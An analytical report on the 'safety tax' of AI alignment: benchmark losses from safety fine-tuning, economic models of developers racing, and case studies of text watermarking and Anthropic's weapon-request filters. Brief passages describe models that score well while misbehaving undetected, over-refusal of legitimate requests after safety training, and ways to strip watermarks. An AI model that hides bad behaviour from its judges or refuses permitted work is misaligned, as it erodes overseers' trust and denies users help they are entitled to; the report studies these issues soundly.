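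The paper calls the resulting safety tax "minimal" and puts it at 2 to 4 points on average across seven tests. But the individual scores show an average loss of about 4.6 points when documents were added throughout training and about 2 when they were added late. Some tests showed larger losses. When documents were added throughout, scores on two tests, of science questions and everyday physical reasoning, each fell by 11 points. Those losses were smaller when documents were added late, but the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 6. The team could not afford to repeat the training runs, so chance may account for some of these differences.

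The table compares ordinary training with the remedies that have such a comparison. Scores in different rows come from different tests.

| Remedy | Model | Score before | After ordinary training | With the remedy | Loss left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data mixed in, SQuADv2 | InstructGPT, 175B | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 | None |
| Pretraining data mixed in, translation | InstructGPT, 175B | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 | 3.2 |
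| Rewritten data, DirectRefusal | s1.1-7B | 57.8 | 18.5 | 48.7 | 9.1 |
| Rewritten data, R1-ACT | s1.1-7B | 57.8 | 21.1 | 42.3 | 15.5 |
| Rewritten data, STAR-1 | s1.1-7B | 57.8 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 13.7 |
| Orthogonal updates, six general tests | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 56.9 | 53.7 | 55.7 | 1.2 |
| SAVeR², against reinforcement learning with a single safety score | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 65.50 | 61.75 | 64.82 | 0.7 |

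Every remedy did better than the ordinary training it was compared with, so a developer has less reason than in 2022 to accept a large loss for the sake of safety. But these comparisons don't show that the loss has fallen over time. OpenAI had already eliminated the SQuADv2 loss in 2022, and four years later rewriting the data still left losses of 9 to 16 points on a reasoning model. Early and recent estimates are also hard to compare, because reasoning models hardly existed when the first estimates appeared and the tests have changed since then.

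### One dataset, several losses

A single estimate of the loss can be a poor guide, as results for the STAR-1 dataset show. Fine-tuning on STAR-1 lowered s1.1-7B's average score by 17.1 points in the DGR paper and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's by 4.0 points in Sun, Liu and colleagues' paper. Both are 7-billion-parameter reasoning models. The averages cover different tests, but the gap is even wider on MATH500, which both papers used. On that test, s1.1-7B lost 27.1 points and the DeepSeek model lost 2.4.

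Estimates of the loss differ even for the same model. The DGR team repeated part of the "Safety Tax" experiment, training s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal. On GPQA, the PhD-level science test, the two studies found similar losses, 23.2 points in the original and 24.7 in the repeat. On MATH500, the loss was 42.8 points in the original but only 18.2 in the repeat. The DGR team limited the reasoning and answer to 5,000 tokens (pieces of words) and used another AI model to mark the answers. Such details, together with chance in training, can evidently cut an estimate by more than half.

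The measured loss also depends on the amount of safety data. The DGR team found that reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4% as they added more DirectRefusal examples. But ten examples raised the average safety score from 38.3 to 89.3, and a thousand raised it only to 99.5. Someone who trains on the full thousand and reports the accuracy lost to safety training is mostly reporting the accuracy lost in gaining the last ten points. Whether those points are worth the lost accuracy depends on what the harmful answers that remain after ten examples contain.

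### Who publishes the estimates

Most of the recent figures come from papers that introduce a remedy, and a remedy looks better when compared with a method that causes a larger loss. The DGR paper, for example, reports a 30.2-point improvement over a method that used the same high learning rate as the "Safety Tax" study, ten times what Zhang, Loye and colleagues had found best for another model. Keeping the earlier study's setting is reasonable, but a lower rate might have left DGR much less to recover.

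In the same paper, the team repeated the training with QLoRA, which adjusts a small add-on to a compressed model. Plain fine-tuning then preserved reasoning ability but did not improve safety, and the scores on three safety tests matched the untrained model's to the decimal. With DGR, the model scored 98.7 on safety and 59.2 on reasoning, slightly above the original 57.8. This is the best evidence that DGR can avoid the loss entirely. But it is weak evidence that DGR beats a well-tuned alternative, because Xue and Mirzasoleiman had made models much safer with a similar add-on and the original DirectRefusal data.

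One way to look for bias is to compare a method's results in its advocates' tests with its results when others test it as a rival. Xue and Mirzasoleiman recommended the add-on method, LoRA, because it preserved reasoning. When Sun, Zhang and colleagues tested it as a rival, it lowered Qwen's instruction-following score by 12.9 points, compared with 7.0 for training all the parameters. SafeChain also did better in the paper that introduced it than in the "Safety Tax" study. Bias would produce such discrepancies, but differences in the models and tests could too.

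Some evidence weighs against the suspicion that researchers exaggerate the losses from rival methods. Sun, Liu and colleagues had as much reason as the DGR team to make the loss from STAR-1 look large, but they reported a loss of only 4 points. Sun, Zhang and colleagues list stronger comparisons with equal computing budgets as future work, effectively admitting that their present ones are incomplete. The suspicion is reasonable, but nobody has shown that such exaggeration explains a particular figure.

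Developers have the opposite incentive when they want to show that a safe product is also a good one. Bai and colleagues presented their results under the heading "Essentially No Cost to Performance". They also reported that small models lost performance, and that a base coding model did slightly better than the RLHF version when its prompt included a few examples. Ouyang and colleagues called RLHF a "low-tax" technique and warned that a high-tax one "might not see adoption", but they also published the DROP scores that their fix had barely improved.

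The summaries of these papers are more optimistic than the results in their tables. This is also true of work from outside the companies. Sun, Liu and colleagues write of "effectively eliminating the safety tax", but their largest model lost 1.3 points on MMLU. Readers can correct for this when the tables are published. But if a developer says that safety training caused no loss in performance and doesn't publish the model's scores from before that training, outsiders can't check the claim.

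### The case for a negative tax

If alignment training makes a model more capable, the tax is negative, and companies will adopt the training even if they don't care about safety. Supporters of this view point to RLHF. Customers prefer models trained with it to base models, and every leading developer adopted it. Bai and colleagues argued that there was little reason to deploy a model without it. Some writers rule out a negative tax by definition. Wang and colleagues, for instance, define the safety tax as a loss that safety fine-tuning will "inevitably" cause. That definition is too narrow, because the gains in the experiments are real.

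RLHF teaches a model to do what the user asks, which customers pay for. It can also teach the model to refuse harmful requests, and some customers would pay to have those refusals removed. InstructGPT is weak evidence for a negative safety tax because, as Bai and colleagues pointed out, OpenAI had not trained it to be harmless. Measuring the loss from harmlessness training would mean comparing a model trained to be helpful and harmless with one trained only to be helpful.

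Anthropic trained preference models, its name for reward models, and found that training one only on harmlessness data made it worse than chance at recognising helpful answers. The two aims therefore conflict, though less in larger models. Giving harmlessness ten times the weight reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% in one with 52 billion. These figures are for reward models, so they suggest that the loss is small in large assistants but don't measure it.

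A deeper objection is that alignment work can improve capability without making safe AI any easier to build relative to unsafe AI. Suppose an unsafe system costs 100 to build and an equally capable safe one costs 130. A new alignment technique then makes training more efficient and saves 20 on either system. Anyone who tests the technique will record a negative tax, because it saves money. But the unsafe system now costs 80 and the safe one 110, so the gap is still 30, and a careless developer can afford the unsafe system sooner.

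Supporters reply that some techniques might not be separable in this way. If a model gained capability only by becoming safer, even a careless developer would have to accept the safety to get the capability. This is the main point of dispute, and RLHF does not settle it in the supporters' favour. Bai and colleagues used the same method to train purely helpful models, which were far easier to provoke into harmful answers. A developer can therefore get the commercial benefit without the refusals. Proposals for an inseparable technique, such as building concern for other people into the way a model plans, remain speculative.

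RLHF rewards behaviour that people recognise as good, so a model may score well on safety and capability tests while behaving badly in ways its judges cannot detect. A negative tax measured on today's assistants therefore gives little information about the tax on aligning systems whose work people cannot check.

### From small open models to frontier models

Most of the recent estimates come from models with between 0.5 billion and 32 billion parameters. Bai and colleagues warned in 2022 that work on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions about larger ones. They expected small models to exaggerate the loss, but later results do not show a steady decline with size. In Sun, Liu and colleagues' tests, the loss from fine-tuning on STAR-1 was 2.5 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 4.0 at 7 billion and 4.7 at 14 billion. In Sun, Zhang and colleagues' tests on three sizes of Qwen, plain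 safety fine-tuning lowered instruction-following by 5.4, 3.3 and 7.0 points, from the smallest model to the largest. Neither set of results is a sound basis for extrapolating to other model sizes.

SAVeR² comes closest to a frontier-scale test. It trained DeepSeek-R1, an open model with 671 billion parameters, for 500 steps on 1,024 chips. The model's MMLU score fell from 86.63 to 85.29, while the share of test prompts on which its reasoning correctly identified the risk rose from 38% to 73%. The comparison included no other general-ability score, so losses could be larger in programming, where the 7-billion-parameter version had its biggest drop.

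Training methods differ as well as size. Tice and colleagues say their models are well behind the frontier, and they left out reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which they say is now common at frontier companies. The DGR experiments used only supervised fine-tuning. Most of the studies also add safety training to someone else's finished model. A frontier developer has the original training data and can train for safety and capability together, as OpenAI did when it repaired InstructGPT, so it can probably avoid some of the damage that adding safety training late causes. It also serves a much wider range of requests than a maths benchmark contains. In the DGR paper, a model trained on a thousand DirectRefusal examples answered only about half of the legitimate requests in a test of over-refusal. A frontier developer's customers would notice that failure long before a loss of a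 few points on MATH500.

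## When does a safety cost stop a competing developer from adopting a measure?

A developer may decline a safety measure if bearing the cost alone would lose it customers, even when every developer would be better off having the measure. A wrong cost estimate can also lead a developer to decline such a measure.

### A worked decision

In this hypothetical example, a developer has revenue of $10 billion a year and spends $4 billion a year on compute. For each 1% that a safety measure adds to the compute bill, the developer loses 2% of its revenue to a rival that does not use the measure. The measure also reduces the developer's expected losses by $0.4 billion a year, for instance by making a $10 billion disaster 4 percentage points less likely.

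| $ billion a year | 5% cost, adopting alone | 5% cost, everyone adopts | 1% cost, adopting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra compute | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Revenue lost to the rival | 1.00 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Total cost | 1.20 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Expected losses avoided | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Net gain | −0.80 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Decision | Decline | Adopt | Adopt |

If the developer adopts the measure alone, it loses $0.24 billion for each 1% of safety cost, so it breaks even at a cost of about 1.7%. If everyone adopts it, the developer loses only $0.04 billion for each 1%, and the break-even cost is 10%. Between 1.7% and 10%, the measure is worthwhile only if rivals adopt it too.

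A promise to adopt the measure together would not hold at a 5% cost. Suppose two identical developers have both adopted it and one quietly drops it. That developer saves $0.2 billion in compute and takes $1 billion of revenue from the other, but loses $0.4 billion of protection, for a net gain of $0.8 billion. At a 1% cost, it would gain only $0.24 billion and lose the same $0.4 billion of protection, so both developers would keep the measure without enforcement.

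Suppose the true cost is 1% but the developer's staff estimate 5%. The developer declines a measure that would have been worth $0.16 billion a year, and it may never discover the mistake, because it never runs the measure and observes the true cost. If it thinks the cost could be either 1% or 5%, it should adopt the measure alone only if it puts the chance of 5% at one in six or less. Errors of this size are realistic, since the drop in maths test scores caused by the STAR-1 dataset differed more than tenfold on one test between two models of the same size. But an error changes the decision only if the estimate and the true cost fall on opposite sides of the break-even point, so a developer that estimates 5% when the true cost is 20% is still right to decline the measure.

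The example ignores the compute a developer saves when it loses customers. Even if all its compute served customers, that saving would be about $0.4 billion at a 5% cost, which is too little to change the decision. The example also assumes that customers would buy just as much if every developer adopted the measure, which makes a common rule look somewhat cheaper than it would be. It leaves out harm to outsiders, customers who would pay extra for a safer product, and any response from the rival.

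### How many customers would leave?

This result depends most on the assumption that the developer loses 2% of revenue for each 1% of cost. If it lost 0.4% or less, it would adopt the measure on its own, even at a 5% cost.

For a measure that only uses more compute, 2% is probably too high a figure for lost revenue. Raising compute spending by 1% costs $40 million, which the developer could recover by raising its prices by 0.4%. It would lose 2% of its revenue only if customers then cut their purchases by about 2.4%, six times the price rise. In the paper on allocating frontier compute, Gan cites estimates that purchases of language-model tokens fall by a percentage only slightly larger than the price rise, at least in the short run. At that rate, the price rise would leave revenue almost unchanged. Customers may respond more strongly once they have had time to switch.

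Data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can easily switch between models, also suggest that price is a weak reason to leave. *State of AI* (2026), a study of its traffic, found that usage overall responded little to price, although hobbyists and some software developers were very sensitive to it. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that closed models, which only their developers can distribute, handled about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens between May and September 2025, at "around six times" the price of open models. (The prices it gives, $1.86 and $0.23 per million tokens, differ by a factor of eight.) Some customers do leave over price. The startup Lindy, for example, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to the cheaper DeepSeek.

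The same data give more reason to worry about lost performance. The open models reached about 90% of the closed models' performance, yet most of the traffic still went to the closed models. Brand, reliability and habit explain some of that. But if customers will pay several times as much for a slightly better model, a safety measure that makes a model 10% worse could drive away far more of them than one that makes it 10% more expensive.

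### When a tenfold cost is acceptable

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike argued that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers who reach a model through a programming interface can switch especially easily. In the worked example, if only one developer adopted a measure with a 10% cost, it would lose $2.4 billion, including $2 billion in revenue.

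Leike reached a very different answer for automated alignment research, in which AI systems do the research needed to make later systems safe. Developers don't compete to sell the output of this research, so an inefficient system drives no customers away. If the research needed compute worth 1% of the cost of developing the next model, a tax of 1,000% would add ten times that amount and bring the total to 11%. In the worked example, where the base is $4 billion of compute, the tax would be $0.4 billion. A 10% cost on everything the developer runs would add the same amount of compute, but would also lose the developer $2 billion in revenue.

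Leike suggested that even a hundredfold tax could be acceptable, but this needs more favourable assumptions. On the same 1% base, it would roughly double the cost of developing the model. A tax that large makes more sense in Leike's other scenario, in which researchers need to discover a method only once and can use it for all later systems. Then the total cost matters only if it exceeds what humanity could raise in time.

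Leike pointed out limits to the argument for tolerating high taxes. If each generation of models carries a much higher performance tax than the last, the taxes compound. Slow research is also a problem, even if expensive research is not, because developers would have to slow down or pause if alignment fell behind capabilities. Automated research is still subject to some competitive pressure, since it uses chips that could have served customers or trained a stronger model.

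### When rivals respond

Economic models of AI competition include the rival's response, which the worked example leaves out. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the earliest of these models, describes n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so choosing more safety sets a team back in the race. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team also has an enmity level e, which is 0 if it does not care who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

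If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each one chooses

s = μ/(e·n), up to a maximum of 1.

A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and beating a successful rival is worth s·e. But it also adds ε to the chance of disaster if it wins, and it wins with probability 1/n. The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, the safety level is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams and the same μ and e, the chance is 80%. Raising μ to 2 reduces the two-team risk to zero, because capability then decides the race and cutting safety gains too little. A low safety cost therefore leads to full adoption here as well, but each extra rival lowers the cost that teams will accept.

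These teams are less safe when they have more information about capability. In the two-team case, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if both teams can see each other's capability, because the leader cuts safety whenever the other team is close behind. If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take larger risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar tendency in human participants, though their behavior is at best a rough guide to how companies behave.

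*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about information. Hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to keep development in step with safety, because one firm can build a lead before its rival reacts. In the model, two profit-maximising firms adjust their speed in response to each other, and risk arises when the leading firm's capability exceeds a steadily rising safety threshold. Both firms do better by keeping pace with the threshold than by racing once the risk from racing exceeds the profit growth they would give up. For example, if racing would raise profits by 10% a year and pacing by 5%, pacing is better for both when racing carries a disaster risk above about 5% a year. At low risk, the firms race. At intermediate risk, either racing or pacing can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. At high risk, only pacing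 can last.

The models' results differ because teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their safety level only once, so a team that learns of a close rival can only cut safety or accept a greater chance of losing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can respond to a rival that speeds up by speeding up too, which gives both firms a reason to hold back. Frontier developers compete over many releases, so the second assumption fits them better. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) describes related work with an intermediate result, in which revealing capabilities lowers risk unless rivalry is intense and cutting corners almost guarantees a win.

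### Whether one developer's restraint spreads

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety, and the more firms there are, the larger the share each puts into speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though the expected payoff from reaching AGI is negative. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it might as well race and hope to win.

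In this model, a firm that credibly commits to moving slowly and safely leads its rivals to slow down too. If so, the worked example is too pessimistic about adopting a measure alone. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds that rivals only partly match the slowdown. Its model covers a takeoff period, in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human experts in every scientific field. Three labs each put 50% of their compute into capability research, finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. If one lab cuts its research to almost nothing, the others cut theirs to 35% and the risk falls to 57%. If a rule held all three to the same low level, the risk would be 6%. One lab's sacrifice therefore achieves about 27% of what the common rule would. A small cut might achieve less, because rivals respond by speeding up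 if the prize for winning is modest compared with what every surviving lab keeps.

The model also gives the benefit a lab requires before it accepts another month of delay. A racing lab accepts the month only if it lowers cumulative hazard, the running total of the monthly catastrophe rate, by at least

N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π.

N is the number of labs and r is the monthly discount rate, here 0.25%. The first term is N times r because each lab counts only its own share of the danger its speed creates. The second term reflects the incentive to win the prize, where κ measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds of winning and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. With three labs, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, a single lab would accept a month's delay only if it reduced the danger by at least about 8.3%. Labs that chose a common pace to maximise their joint payoff would accept the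 same delay for a reduction of only 0.25%. A safety measure that takes a month can therefore bring the industry 33 times the benefit needed to justify the delay and still be barely acceptable to a single lab.

That multiple depends on assumed inputs rather than measurements. Gan set κ so that racing labs would choose the 50% research share, and took the 75% risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. With a starting risk of 25%, the multiple falls from 33 to 6.9. If the risk is below about 11.8%, no value of κ makes labs choose the 50% share. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5–10%, though not specifically for a full-speed takeoff.

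The model also leaves out revenue from customers. When Gan requires every lab to put 25% of its compute into safety instead of 5%, the labs raise their research share to 75% and leave nothing for customers. The risk falls only to 53.6%. Real developers need customers to pay for their chips, so they could not offset a safety requirement to that extent.

### Cheaper compute

A government could also change the adoption decision by making compute cheaper or dearer. In Jensen and colleagues' model, each developer buys compute and divides it between performance, p, and safety, s:

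p = B·X_p^β and s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ)

X_p and X_s are the amounts of compute used for performance and safety, A and B are productivity levels, and α and β set how quickly each output grows with compute. The safety level s is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster. Jensen and colleagues use θ for the safety tax, which describes how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. This is different from the alignment tax that benchmark studies measure.

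When developers are identical, cheaper compute makes a disaster less likely only if θ is below α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer quadruples the compute it uses for both safety and performance. If θ is 0, its odds of avoiding disaster double. If θ is 1, they stay the same. If θ is 2, they halve, because the more capable system needs more safety work than the extra compute provides.

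Subsidising only one developer has less predictable effects. A large enough subsidy makes a disaster very unlikely, because the other developers can no longer compete and the favoured one can afford to be careful. A moderate subsidy to the developer that fears disaster most can make a disaster more likely, because its rival neglects safety to keep up. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model numerically for many sets of assumptions, so the patterns have not been proven to hold in general.

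Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues agree that extra resources can either raise or lower risk, but in their model the effect depends on the number of firms, with risk falling when there are few and rising when there are many. A government using their model would count the competitors before subsidising compute. It would need to know θ to use Jensen and colleagues' model instead, and nobody has measured θ for frontier models.

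### Who gives up the compute?

Gan's paper on allocating compute examines whether the compute for extra safety work should come from customers or from capability research. It models a regulator that seeks the lowest risk of catastrophe for a given loss of service to customers. In the main case, customers can lose services worth 11.5% of what they would otherwise receive during the takeoff period. This raises the safety share of compute from 5% to 14.8% and cuts the risk from 75% to 58%. Doing more of the safety work early lowers the risk further, to 51%, because knowledge gained early protects against more of the later danger.

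Taking compute from capability research delays both better models and the day when the research chips become free to serve customers. Whether to take compute for extra safety work from research or from serving customers depends on how many of those chips customers could then use. If customers could use more than 63.5% of all compute after the takeoff period, the safety compute should come from serving customers. If they could use less, some of it should come from capability research.

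If research takes more than about 64% of a developer's compute, the developer loses less by taking compute from research than from customers, however much compute customers could use later, because slowing research causes so little delay. Gan reports from Anthropic's registration statement that paying customers accounted for at most 38% of its compute spending in 2025 and 27% in the first half of 2026. The remainder, at least 62% and 73%, includes free users and internal use, so research alone could still be below 64%. For OpenAI, Gan cites an estimate of about half in 2025. The token-demand estimates also favour taking compute from research, because they imply that customers value additional compute much less than the compute they already have.

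This result is for a single regulated developer, with a 12-month limit on delays standing in for competition. A developer with real competitors might refuse to give up research compute, even when that costs customers less, because it would lose part of its lead. The two papers by Gan support opposite conclusions here, and the one on racing is closer to the decision a company faces without a rule.

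Compute shares and short-run responses to price are the best-measured inputs in these models. Enmity, the size of the prize, the advantage of a month's lead and the probability of catastrophe are assumptions. The 2% in the worked example is also an assumption, although a developer could test it by applying a safety measure to some of its customers and counting how many leave.

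## What have developers done when they had a cost figure?

There are only a few public cases in which a developer measured the cost of a safety measure and then decided whether to adopt it. The cost figure mattered if a different figure would have led to a different decision. This is hard for outsiders to judge, because a company can adopt a measure to obey a law, avoid lawsuits or protect its reputation, and later cite its low cost.

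### Google's watermark

Google and OpenAI both developed text watermarks, but for about two years they made opposite decisions about using them. A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words that software can detect with the right key.

Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe Google's method, SynthID-Text. A language model gives each possible next token a probability and picks one at random, and SynthID-Text changes how that random pick works. It combines a secret key with the previous four tokens to produce a seed, and the seed gives every candidate token a series of scores, each 0 or 1. The software then draws candidates according to the model's own probabilities and runs a knockout tournament. The higher score wins each match, chance settles ties, and the overall winner becomes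 the next token. To check a text of T tokens after a tournament of m rounds, the detector averages the scores:

Score = (1/mT) · Σ_t Σ_ℓ g_ℓ(x_t, r_t)

Here g_ℓ(x_t, r_t) is the score of token x_t in round ℓ, given the seed r_t. Ordinary text averages about 0.5, and watermarked text scores higher.

A watermark hurts performance if it pushes the model towards words it would not otherwise choose. With two candidates in each match this doesn't happen on average, because two different candidates are equally likely to win. With three candidates the watermark is easier to detect, but the wording shifts. If the software draws "cold" twice and "chilly" once, "cold" should win two times in three, but it wins only seven times in twelve, because both copies have the same score and lose together. Google uses two candidates in its products, so it limited the harm to performance partly by accepting a watermark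 that is harder to detect.

On a 7-billion-parameter model, the watermark raised the time per token by 0.57%, from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds. The extra computation does not grow with model size, so the percentage would be smaller for a larger model.

To measure the effect on quality, Google sent a random share of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one. Across nearly 20 million responses, the rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differed by 0.01% and 0.02%. Both differences slightly favoured the watermark but were within the range of chance. Raters who compared a smaller model's watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side also had no significant preference. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that the watermark makes repeated answers to the same question somewhat less varied, which a user rating one answer would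 not notice.

Google then deployed the watermark in Gemini, and Dathathri and colleagues present the deployment as a consequence of the test. This is plausible. In Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024), Pushmeet Kohli, a co-author of the paper, says that a sophisticated method is no use if it can't work at the scale on which people use AI. A clear fall in ratings would probably have stopped the deployment or led the team to adjust the method. But a cost near zero is not in itself a reason to deploy a watermark, so Google must also have expected a benefit, whether to its reputation or to the public. The European Union's legal duty to mark text was still about two years away, so it could have influenced Google only if the company was preparing early.

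### OpenAI's survey

OpenAI measured a different cost, the risk that watermarks would reduce use of ChatGPT. In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported from internal documents that the company had surveyed ChatGPT users in April 2023. According to results quoted on a blog by the software developer Willison (2024), nearly 30% of users said they would use ChatGPT less if it deployed watermarks and a rival didn't, and 69% believed that detection technology would lead to false accusations. In a worldwide survey that OpenAI commissioned the same month, people supported an AI detection tool by four to one. The Decoder (2024), also summarising the Journal, wrote that OpenAI's tool had been ready for about a year and could reportedly be released at the press of a button.

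The 30% is a poor forecast of lost business. People don't always do what they tell a survey, and using ChatGPT "less" could mean skipping one essay or cancelling a subscription. If those users were otherwise typical and cut their use by a tenth, total use would fall by 3%. If they cut it by half, it would fall by 15%. A company might accept a 3% loss but not a 15% loss, and the survey result is consistent with either. The question did suit a company deciding alone, because it specified that a rival would not use watermarks. The 30% doesn't measure how users would react if every company used them.

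Google's and OpenAI's figures measure different things, and they are compatible because a watermark can drive users away without making any answer worse. Google compared watermarked and unwatermarked text within Gemini. Users who objected to watermarks on principle, or who wanted to pass off Gemini's work as their own, could have been in either group, so the test could detect worse writing but not lost customers. OpenAI asked about customers and did not measure the quality of the writing.

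The survey may not have been why OpenAI held back. OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), updated in the same month as the Journal's report, gives other reasons and does not mention the survey. The company wrote that people could easily defeat the watermark by translating the text, rewording it with another model, or having the model insert a special character between all the words and then deleting it. It also worried that a watermark could stigmatise non-native English speakers who use AI as a writing aid. Its teams had prioritised images and audio because they considered those riskier.

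Those are real problems, but ease of removal cannot explain why the two companies chose differently, because Google deployed its watermark even though Dathathri and colleagues acknowledged that paraphrasing weakens it too. The survey is a better explanation, but the evidence for it is circumstantial. It consists of an internal document that raised the concern and a tool that the company did not release.

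Willison pointed out a further problem with watermarking when rivals don't. Anyone determined to cheat can switch to a model without a watermark, so watermarking is ineffective as well as a competitive disadvantage. By contrast, a filter that stops a developer's model from helping with a weapon at least protects that developer from disasters caused by its own model, whatever its rivals do.

### After the European law

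Article 50 of the EU's AI Act changed the decision when it took effect on August 2, 2026. It requires providers to mark AI-generated output so that its origin can be detected and verified, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) announced on August 14 that future Claude models would watermark their text to comply, using a version of Google's method. OpenAI followed on October 5. It had already added Google's SynthID watermark to images in May and to audio in July, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

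The objections of 2024 still applied when OpenAI announced its text watermark. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reported the company's test results. At a target false-positive rate of 1%, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and about 95% of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics, where a writer has less choice of words. Changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17%. OpenAI limited the detector to approved researchers and expert organisations, citing missed watermarks and false positives. False positives matter to people who have never used ChatGPT. If schools ran a million human-written essays through a detector with a 1% false-positive rate, it would wrongly flag 10,000 of them.

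The law therefore explains OpenAI's change of course much better than a new cost figure or a technical breakthrough does. But the law also changed the cost. OpenAI's survey question supposed that a rival would not use watermarks, and that is largely no longer true in the EU because the law applies to every provider serving that market. It can still be true elsewhere, where OpenAI left the watermark off by default. Customers who build on its models through the programming interface can switch it on in any country.

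OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. The company said that starting in one region gave it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback", in a passage quoted by Reece (2026), a blogger who called the whole idea largely misguided. This choice would make sense if OpenAI still believed its 2023 survey, but also if it thought little of the technology and wanted to do no more than the law required.

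Anthropic applied its watermark worldwide, writing that it did not yet have a durable way to limit it by region. That difficulty helped spread the safety measure to places where no law required it. InfoQ (2026) reported that the watermark covers the website, the programming interface, the Claude Code programming tool and partners' cloud services, with no added delay or change in price.

This difference between the companies has created a rough test of OpenAI's survey. Outside the EU, Claude's new models watermark their text and ChatGPT by default does not, which is the situation OpenAI asked its users to imagine, with the companies reversed. Inside the EU, both companies are introducing watermarks. If customers leave over watermarks, Claude should do worse against ChatGPT outside the EU than inside it. A new model or a price cut would affect both regions, so its effect would mostly cancel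 out. The comparison would be imperfect, because Anthropic is adding the watermark to older models gradually and customers in the two regions may want different things. It would still be better evidence than the survey's 30%, because it would measure what customers did.

Developers mainly used cost figures to reassure people once the law had settled the decision. Anthropic told customers that internal tests had found no effect on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's text, and cited Google's Gemini experiment. That experiment is good evidence about the method, but Google ran it on a different model two years earlier. A European Commission (2026) study of marking methods also found that they do not significantly lower text quality and that they need limited computation compared with generating the text. No provider was going to withdraw a watermark over those findings, though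 a bad result could have led providers to mark text another way.

Some writers object to watermarking however small its measured effect on quality. Keyvan (2026), in *AI text watermarking and quality loss*, quotes the technology writer John Gruber, who finds it unacceptable for a tool to sacrifice "an iota" of clarity or quality for the sake of hidden clues. No experiment can show that the loss is exactly zero, so no figure would meet that standard. Two bloggers can't represent customers in general, but their objections show that the dislike OpenAI found in 2023 can exist without any visible fall in quality.

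### Anthropic's filters

Most of the cost of filters is extra computing and refused requests, both of which a developer can measure before release. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two filters, one that reads the user's request and one that reads Claude's answer as it appears. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a list of permitted and forbidden content, which it calls a constitution.

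To estimate the extra computing, the team averaged the length of the requests and answers in 1,000 random exchanges from Claude.ai, its chat service. It then calculated how many tokens each filter would read and write for an average exchange. Some alternative filters, made by giving a general model instructions, write out their reasoning before giving a result, so the team ran those on the same exchanges and counted the words they produced. The trained output filter produces a score instead of text, which saves computing.

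The trained filters added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 in every million requests. A developer that spends $1 billion a year on answering requests would pay another $237 million, so the paper's appendix understates the extra cost when it describes it as not significant. Because the filters are meant to block help with chemical, biological and similar weapons, the added refusals probably fall mostly on people with legitimate questions about chemistry and biology, for whom the rate would be much higher.

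These figures came from Anthropic's second attempt. Its first prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing, so Anthropic redesigned the filters instead of releasing that version. This is one of the better examples of a cost measurement changing what a developer did, although it changed the design of the filters and not the decision to have them.

Anthropic began using filters of this kind in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Its published safety policy called for stronger protection once a model might substantially help someone make such weapons, and the company said it could no longer rule that out. The 23.7% overhead did not trigger the decision, and Anthropic would probably have decided the same way at 15% or 30%. An overhead of several hundred per cent might have changed the decision, since Anthropic would then have had to choose between its policy and a product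 it could afford to run. Reputation was plausibly a motive too, since the company would have looked bad if it had ignored its published policy on the first model to which the stronger protections applied.

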